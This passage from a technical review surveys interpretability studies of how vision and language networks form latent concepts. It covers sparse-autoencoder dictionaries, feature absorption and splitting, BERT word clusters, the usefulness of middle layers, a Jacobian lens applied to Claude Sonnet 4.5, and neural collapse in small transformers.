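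It is also hard to say which of CLIP's concepts go beyond its labels, because it has no fixed list of classes and learned from images with captions, which often mention riders, beaches and colours. DINOv2, another vision transformer, learned from images alone. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the entries of autoencoders fitted to every layer of DINOv2 with ImageNet's hierarchy of classes. It finds signs of this hierarchy in the later layers, which fits the probe results of Malashin and colleagues.

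Lim and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the entries. They used LLaVA-NeXT, which passes CLIP's activations to a language model that writes the answer. Its caption for an underwater photograph covered four topics, each with a corresponding group of entries. When the researchers set one group to zero, the model dropped that topic from the caption and kept the others. For an optical illusion, the model described a duck, although rabbit entries were also active. After the researchers removed the duck entries and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit.

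In another photograph, a gloved hand held a cup. An entry for gloves was active, but the model answered that the cup was on a surface. It answered correctly when the question mentioned a mitten. The vision transformer had apparently represented the glove, but the language model had not connected it with the word "hand". These few chosen examples show that such entries can affect an answer, but not how often they do.

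### Splitting "contains vegetables"

A dictionary for a whole layer may contain entries for almost anything. To look for finer concepts inside a labelled one, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start with a network that has a separate representation for each labelled concept. For the concept "contains vegetables", the network computes one list of numbers, $\hat{c}^+$, for the case in which vegetables are present and another, $\hat{c}^-$, for the case in which they are absent. It then mixes them according to the probability $\hat{p}$ that the image contains vegetables:

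$$\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^-$$

The final layer predicts the answer to the main task from these mixtures. If that answer depends on which vegetable is in the picture, encoding onions and carrots differently in $\hat{c}$ can improve the prediction, even though both have the same concept label.

Their method, Concept Splitting, collects the mixtures for all the training images and separates those where the network predicts vegetables ($\hat{p} > 0.5$) from those where it doesn't. It trains a sparse autoencoder on each set. Each dictionary entry becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it receive a new label. The researchers then train a second, hierarchical network on both the original and new labels. The network that first processes the image can be an ordinary ResNet, so the method isn't specific to transformers.

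For five datasets, Hill and colleagues withheld labels for finer concepts from training. They matched each withheld concept with the most similar discovered one if the AUC between them was above 0.7. The table compares the hierarchical network's average AUC for the matched concepts on new images with that of a network with the same design but no labels for sub-concepts.

| Dataset | With Concept Splitting | Without |
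|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The advantage over the control is consistent, but the control's scores are high too, probably in part because only the best matches were kept. The averages also leave out every discovered sub-concept without a match, so they measure how accurate the matched sub-concepts were, not what share of the dictionary made sense.

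Correcting the network's mistakes about sub-concepts often improved its answers on the main task. Some corrections had no effect or made the answers very slightly worse.

ImageNet has no such withheld labels, so the researchers named the discovered sub-concepts with CLIP and asked 20 people about them. People accepted the name as an example of the parent concept in 67.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for random words. That figure falls to 60.6% without the 7.3% of answers that called the two names the same, which hardly counts as finding a finer concept. People agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. Images of the same parent concept would have been a harder and more useful control than random images, because they would test whether the finer distinction is real.

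*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) added a third level to the method. Each entry in the main dictionary has its own small dictionary, which the autoencoder can use only when the main entry is active. If the main entry means "apple", an entry in the smaller dictionary might mean "red apple". In a new set of artificial kitchen images, the average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients such as apples and 0.79 for their varieties, and most of the varieties on the researchers' list had a matching entry in every run. Only these images had labels for the third level, so it is unclear how well the method would find such fine distinctions in real photographs.

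### Splitting and absorption

If a dictionary contains entries for "bird" and "chicken", a photograph of a chicken often activates only the "chicken" entry, although both apply. Researchers call this feature absorption, in which a specific entry takes over part of a general concept and the general entry stays off in those cases.

The pressure to use few entries helps explain why. Suppose a layer has two units, one for features all birds share and one for features particular to chickens, and a photograph of a chicken gives (3, 4). A dictionary with the entries (1, 0) for "bird" and (0, 1) for "chicken" reconstructs this with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A dictionary whose "chicken" entry is (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it equally well using that entry alone, with an activation of 5. The penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the second dictionary. Its "bird" entry then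 means something like "bird, except chickens", although a researcher who looked only at the images that activate it most strongly would probably not notice the exception.

An autoencoder could treat horses the same way. If its "horse" entry did not activate for mounted horses, the gap would be in the autoencoder's dictionary. It would not mean that the vision transformer represents mounted horses as something other than horses.

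Feature splitting is a different problem, in which several dictionary entries share one concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bird's striped belly, where one entry represents stripes and another represents the belly. Neither entry matches "striped belly" well, though together they could represent it. The number of entries in a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many concepts a network has. The researcher chooses that number, as with the number of groups in k-means.

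Certain autoencoders cannot make some distinctions, however well they are trained. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when a group of entries can be active together for exactly those examples. In an autoencoder with ReLU and no TopK step, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several entries are all active is therefore convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points. If mounted horses lay at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and riderless ones at (1, 0), any group of entries active together for all the mounted horses would also be active for the riderless ones. Zhang and colleagues note that this limit can apply when separating a narrow concept from the rest of its parent concept.

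Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measured how well dictionaries form hierarchies in practice. They compared six kinds of autoencoder on the image representations of CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, a model that handles both text and images. For most of them, a program linked a general entry $p$ to a specific entry $c$ when $p$ was usually active on images that activated $c$:

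$$P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$$

If 95 of the 100 images that activate "tennis racket" also activate "tennis", the probability of "tennis" given "tennis racket" is 0.95. The program used 500,000 images to build the links, and the researchers tested the links on another 500,000.

In a standard TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP, about a third of the entries belonged to some hierarchy. Child entries were usually more specific than their parents, and children of the same parent resembled each other. Almost all the hierarchies had only two levels. Another design produced deeper hierarchies, with 1,147 of its 3,341 linked entries at the third level or below, but entries became clearly more specific only from the first level to the second.

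The activations were less orderly than the links. Even when a general and a specific entry were both active, the general one often responded weakly when the specific one responded strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. They suspect that avoiding it would mean giving up some of the sparsity that makes a dictionary easy to read.

Forcing a hierarchy on the dictionary did not solve the problem. One of the six designs, which inspired the two-level autoencoder in *Digging Deeper*, gives each general entry its own set of specific entries. In CLIP, this design's specific entries were rarely more specific than the general entries they belonged to. The kitchen results are better evidence for this kind of design because the researchers could check them against real labels. However, the autoencoder in that case worked on representations that training had already sorted by concept.

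Individual hierarchies can also show how the network learned. One grouped several kinds of bird, with roosters, hens and eggs under "chicken", and included angels, presumably because they have wings. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". These look nothing alike, so the connection probably comes from the word "pool" in CLIP's captions, which would mean that a concept can come from language even when no class label names it.

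The difficulties were similar for all three vision models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the autoencoders train. A shallow hierarchy in an autoencoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the vision transformer's own representation is shallow.

### Birds with one feature changed

Klotz and colleagues compared dictionaries with people's labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The bird labels describe details such as the colour and pattern of each body part. Because a dictionary can split one concept across several entries, a program could match each label with up to three. It picked the entry that matched best, then looked for another to cover the remaining images. For example, if ten photographs show a striped belly and one entry is active for six of them and no others, its F1 score is 0.75. Adding a second entry that is active for exactly the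 other four raises the score to 1.

These groups matched the labels better than single entries did, but linear probes trained on the same representations did much better. The dictionaries had therefore recovered only part of the information as separate entries. The lack of an entry for a concept does not prove that the network lacks the concept, and neither does a failed probe.

An entry can match "spotted breast" merely because spotted breasts are common in birds with long beaks. To test this, the researchers used an image generator to change one feature of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background. In the everyday scenes, they removed one type of object. They checked the edited images by hand, then measured

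$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is the average change in whether the entries for the new feature are active, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is the same for the old feature. Suppose that in 100 pairs of images the "spotted" entries turn on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" entries turn off 40 times and on 10 times. The score is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85.

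Trained autoencoders scored clearly above zero on this test, while an untrained autoencoder and random activations scored close to zero. The monosemanticity score, a popular measure of whether an entry has a single meaning, was nearly the same for all three when averaged over all entries. Grandien and colleagues use that score to decide which of two entries is more specific. They apply it to individual entries and checked their measures against ImageNet's known hierarchy, so the similar averages call for caution about their results but don't invalidate them.

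Larger dictionaries were not always better. For the everyday scenes, matches with the labels improved up to about 500 to 1,000 entries and then levelled off, while the response to edits eventually got worse in three of the four kinds of autoencoder. In the standard TopK version trained on birds, the response peaked early and then fell sharply even as the matches kept improving. With more entries, it is more likely that one will match a label by chance.

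After these tests, it is still reasonable to claim that autoencoders find entries in vision transformers that respond to particular visible features, and that some of these entries form sensible pairs of general and specific concepts. But a dictionary is not a complete list of a network's concepts, and an entry called "bird" does not cover all birds.

These tests lack a control needed for the claim about early and late layers, an autoencoder trained on a vision transformer with random weights. Klotz and colleagues randomised the autoencoder but not the transformer, and they studied representations of whole images instead of comparing layers. Colour entries might appear even if the transformer is untrained, since Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet. If so, the colour entries that Lim and colleagues found in CLIP's early layers would be weak evidence of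 what CLIP had learned there. Entries for objects and scenes are less likely to appear without that training.

### A denoiser that groups dogs by pose

CLIP's captions may have supplied the connection between swimming pools and billiards. Language can't have influenced the network in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025), which learned only to remove noise from ImageNet photographs. It is a convolutional network, not a transformer, and it had neither labels nor captions. For each photograph $x$, a program adds random noise $z$ of strength $\sigma$, and training minimises the squared error of the network's estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean photograph:

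$$\left\|x - \hat{x}(x+\sigma z)\right\|^2$$

To do this well, a network has to distinguish patterns that are likely in photographs from patterns that are probably noise. The researchers studied the middle of the network, which has 512 channels, and averaged each channel's activation over the image. They measured how many channels an image uses with the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{d\,\sum_i a_i^2}$$

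For four channels ($d = 4$), the ratio is 0.25 when the activations are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and 1 when all four are equal. Typical images had ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the representation was fairly sparse even without an autoencoder. Some channels responded to most images, while others were highly selective, including one for dog faces and one for birds on branches.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues then grouped the images with k-means. One group contained athletes and dogs on grass, another contained sea creatures against blue water, and a third contained round objects. K-means grouped dogs by pose instead of breed, and cars by the direction they faced. The groups reflected the overall layout of a scene and some of its details, and only partly matched ImageNet's classes. The researchers judged this from examples, without scoring the agreement.

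They also report that the groups were better separated than the classes, but this comparison favours the groups because k-means is designed to find compact ones. In a more convincing test, the researchers started k-means from the average representation of each ImageNet class. Although this starting point favoured the classes, k-means still regrouped the images by the general look of the scene. A probe might nevertheless be able to read breed from the same activations.

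## Language models: word groups and layers without class labels

The denoiser grouped dogs by pose without labels or captions because its training target came from the photographs themselves. Language models also get their targets from their training data. BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, learned by predicting hidden words, such as "fence" in "The horse jumped over the fence". Most recent chatbots use networks that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it.

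The hidden or next word takes the place of a label. If $w$ is the correct word and $c$ is the text that the network receives, the loss is

$$-\log p(w \mid c)$$

If the next word is "fence" and the network gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, whether the remaining probability goes to "hurdle" or to "Tuesday". The target doesn't label "fence" and "hurdle" as nouns, or as things a horse might jump. Any grouping by grammar, topic or meaning that the network learns is therefore latent.

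### A tree of clusters from BERT's last layer

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, looked for such groups in a 12-layer version of BERT. They ran 250,000 news sentences through it and kept about 210,000 occurrences of words, leaving out grammatical words such as "the" and words that appeared only once or more than ten times. In every layer, each occurrence had its own list of activations, which depended on the rest of the sentence.

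They used agglomerative clustering and, at each step, chose the merger that added least to the total squared distance between the occurrences and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the merger adds

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

Here are six occurrences with invented activations for two units.

| Word | Context | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
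|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 9.6% | 8 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 percent | 8 | 2 |
| 9.6 | 9.6 billion euros | 8 | 5 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 million dollars | 8 | 6 |
| Munich | a match in Munich | 1 | 3 |
| Hamburg | a match in Hamburg | 1 | 4 |

The first three mergers each add 0.5 and produce a cluster of percentages, one of amounts of money and one of towns. The percentages and the money merge next, because merging them adds 16, while merging either with the towns would add 53. In the resulting tree, percentages and amounts of money are siblings under "decimal numbers". "9.6" appears in both the percentage and money clusters because it occurs in different contexts.

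Dalvi and colleagues found these two sibling clusters in BERT's twelfth layer. Ordinary grammatical tags put all such numbers in one category, so a probe for those tags would not have shown the difference.

The tree shows which groups are close, but researchers have to decide how many clusters to cut it into. Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 per layer, because fewer left many very large clusters and more produced many with under five different words. Two standard measures for choosing the number gave unreliable results.

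Three people then examined 279 of the last layer's clusters, with access to the original sentences, and judged 243 meaningful. They also considered 187 pairs of sibling clusters and found that 142 made sense as a larger group, such as American and British rock bands. Most of the names they gave the clusters described meaning, and some were very specific, such as places in Germany. Other clusters combined several properties, such as superlative adjectives ending in "-est".

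The standard for "meaningful" was generous, since a cluster qualified if its words shared only an ending or a hyphen. Clusters from an untrained BERT would have been a useful control, because repeated words and words with shared pieces might form recognisable groups even without training.

Some groups also reflect associations in the training text. One cluster combined words for female relatives with "maid" and "nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff, although the headline didn't indicate anyone's sex.

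### Spelling, meaning and grammar across the layers

In the usual account of language models, which resembles the one for image classifiers, lower layers represent surface features and vocabulary, middle layers represent grammar, and upper layers represent meaning. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) attributes this account to studies from 2019, including one by Tenney and colleagues.

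Dalvi and colleagues also conclude that shallow lexical groups give way to semantic ones, but their counts fit this pattern less clearly. People had labelled only the last layer, so the researchers used existing categories to compare all the layers. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. In the last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, such as "plural noun", and 229 matched a pattern of capital letters. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad ones raised the part-of-speech matches to about 50% of clusters.

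Clusters based on shared letter sequences were most common in the embedding layer, where BERT looks up a stored list of numbers for each token, and became rarer in every later layer. Part-of-speech clusters were most common in the middle and upper layers. Both findings fit the usual account, but clusters that matched groups of related meanings in WordNet and LIWC, a psychological word list, were most common near the input. Clusters for family relations and directions in space, for example, appeared in the lower layers.

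These two results are compatible because "meaning" covers both what a word means by itself and what it means in a sentence. BERT's embeddings can store the similarity between "aunt" and "mother" before the model processes any context. Whether "9.6" is a percentage or an amount of money depends on the neighbouring words, so BERT can only make that distinction in the layers after the embeddings.

Language models differ from image networks mainly in what their early layers receive. An early unit in VGG-16 receives only a few pixels, too few to show a rider, whereas the first layer of a language model already receives the word "rider". Early layers of a language model can therefore group words by fairly high-level concepts. In both kinds of network, however, concepts that require combining several parts of the input tend to appear later.

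Dalvi and colleagues scaled each category's counts to that category's highest count, so the curves show where a category peaks but not which category is most common in a layer. A cluster can also make sense without matching any category. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) describes one containing both "Swedish" and "Sweden", which are different parts of speech but share a clear theme.

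### Why the middle layers are often the most useful

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested whether a language model's last layer gives the best summary of a text, as it would if meaning kept accumulating towards the output. They studied several models, including BERT, Llama 3, Pythia and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. They used each layer's activations to represent whole texts and compared the layers on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping them by topic.

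In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one, with average improvements ranging from 2% to 16%. The comparison somewhat favours the earlier layers because there are many of them to pick the best from. But the best layer was often about halfway through the network, which chance alone would not explain.

Skean and colleagues connect this with how widely a text's tokens spread out in a layer. If $p_i$ is the share of their total squared activation that lies along direction $i$, one measure of this spread is the entropy

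$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy $S$ is 1.39 when four directions are equally important, and 0.17 when one direction has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each. In Pythia, which predicts the next token, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. The researchers suggest that the middle layers discard irrelevant detail while keeping what matters about the text. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, presumably because it receives the words on both sides of a token, which makes compression less necessary.

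The same study compared five vision transformers. For four of them, including DINOv2, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose until the final layers. The fifth, AIM, learned to predict the next patch of an image from the earlier ones. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in the language models, so the difference between language and vision models may depend more on the training task than on whether the input is text or images.

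Predicting the next item can't be the whole explanation, because BERT isn't trained to do that and its middle layers also outperformed its last one. A broader explanation is that the last layers specialise in the task the network was trained on. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites studies of networks trained to colour in grey photographs, in which the middle layers were also better for classification. A classifier trained and tested on ImageNet classes is tested on the task it was trained for, so we should expect its last layers to do well.

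Comparisons between languages show a similar pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews a study in which multilingual models' representations of different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the network, then less alike. The model has to continue an English sentence in English and a French one in French, even if they mean the same thing.

### Citrus fruits and the second half of "crookedly"

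At each position in the text, a language model keeps a list of activations that every layer updates. It multiplies the final list by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last few layers therefore have to make the right next token score highest, whatever else the middle layers represent.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activations $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. On 1,000 pieces of text, they calculated how small changes in that layer would affect the final layer. They averaged the results into a matrix $J_\ell$ and applied the model's own scoring step:

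$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here, norm rescales the activations. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

In one test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". At the token "ook", partway through "crookedly", the top words read from the intermediate layers included "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top entry was "edly", the token that completes the word.

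Gurnee and colleagues find these representations between about 38 and 92 on a depth scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 is the last. The lens gives mostly noise below 38 and mostly the next token above 92. The first layers therefore depend heavily on the current token and the last layers on the next token, while the layers in between hold more abstract content.

The noise in the early layers could be a fault of the lens, so the researchers also tested the boundary without it. They replaced the input for a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $e_A$ and $e_B$:

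$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

In the early layers, increasing $\alpha$ gradually moved the activations from one country towards the other. From about layer 38, the activations stayed close to one country until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other. This supports the idea that something changes at that depth, although the test used only country names.

The depths apply to concepts that the model can readily put into words, which account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Much of the grammatical information seems to lie outside these concepts, and a model can use a grammatical category without representing its name. When the researchers asked the model for the next word of a passage, it correctly supplied an adjective, but the lens did not show "adjective" at any position. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective"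 appeared at three positions in the same passage.

### Red circles and red squares before collapse

It is unclear why training a model to predict single words leads it to group related contexts. One explanation is that the same words can follow similar contexts. "Beaches" or "skyscrapers" can follow "San Francisco is famous for its", as well as similar phrases about other cities. But a passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so it has only one next word in the training text. Researchers call this target one-hot because it puts all the probability on one word.

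With one-hot targets, neural collapse would erase the similarities and preserve only whether two contexts have the same next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this prediction in *Structure Before Collapse* by training small transformers on three artificial languages.

The simplest language has 800 inputs, each made up of a unique number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct answer is one of eight labels, in this case "red circle". No label indicates that red circles and red squares have anything in common. The researchers compared the last layer's representations with two ideal patterns.

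| Pair of inputs | Similarity by shared attributes | Similarity after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | 2 | 1 |
| A red circle and a red square | 1 | 0 |
| A red circle and a blue square | 0 | 0 |

The models first represented inputs as similar when they shared attributes. After 30 passes through the data, this pattern was clear in the largest model's representations, and for some models the correlation with it came close to 1. That correlation then fell, while the correlation with the collapsed pattern kept rising. The largest models showed both stages most strongly, so a lack of room to separate the inputs does not alone explain why they grouped them.

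The two ideal patterns correlate at about 0.71 for this language, so even a fully collapsed representation would seem to preserve a lot of the original structure. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, and found the same rise and fall.

They explain the early stage with a simpler model that adds up a learned vector for each part of the input and rescales the sum to length 1. Suppose training starts from weights that favour no label. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the representations for the eight labels change by approximately

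$$\alpha\eta\, W\left(I + m B^\top B\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, $W$ contains a target direction for each label, $m$ is the number of inputs per label, and $B^\top B$ counts the attributes that two labels share. With 100 inputs per label, a red circle moves towards its own target with a weight of 201. It also moves towards each of the four labels that share its colour or shape, with a weight of 100, but not towards the other three. This happens because every red square in the training data also changes the vector for "red", which red circles use too.

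The later stage is possible because each unique number has its own vector, so training can eventually move one input without moving any other. At the best possible fit, the simplified model has the same angle between every pair of different labels. But without the rescaling to length 1, it keeps the shared attributes permanently, so whether the structure lasts depends partly on the network's design.

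The other two languages were closer to real ones. In one, the subject and verb together determined which objects could follow, much as "the cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie". In the other, the relevant word depended on the sentence's nested structure. Similarity by shared categories again peaked early and then weakened, but traces of it remained after 10,000 passes. In the nested language, these traces were strongest in models with few units per layer.

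This resembles what Malashin and colleagues found in ImageNet classifiers, where the match with WordNet rose and then fell. The five-label experiment on CIFAR-10 is less similar, because it concerned differences between photographs with the same label, and those differences remained after 1,000 passes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their result also helps explain such findings in images, but they tested only artificial languages.

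In the colour-and-shape language, similarities between related labels could persist in the early and middle layers after weakening in the last layer. In the other two languages, the upper layers often represented both the shared categories and the exact labels. Structure therefore does not appear in the same order during training as it does through the layers.

Real language models typically don't train on the same text thousands of times, so they may finish training before this kind of collapse occurs. Zhao and colleagues leave that question open. They also note that the first few words of a text recur with different continuations, but it is unclear how much a model learns about similarity from those short contexts.
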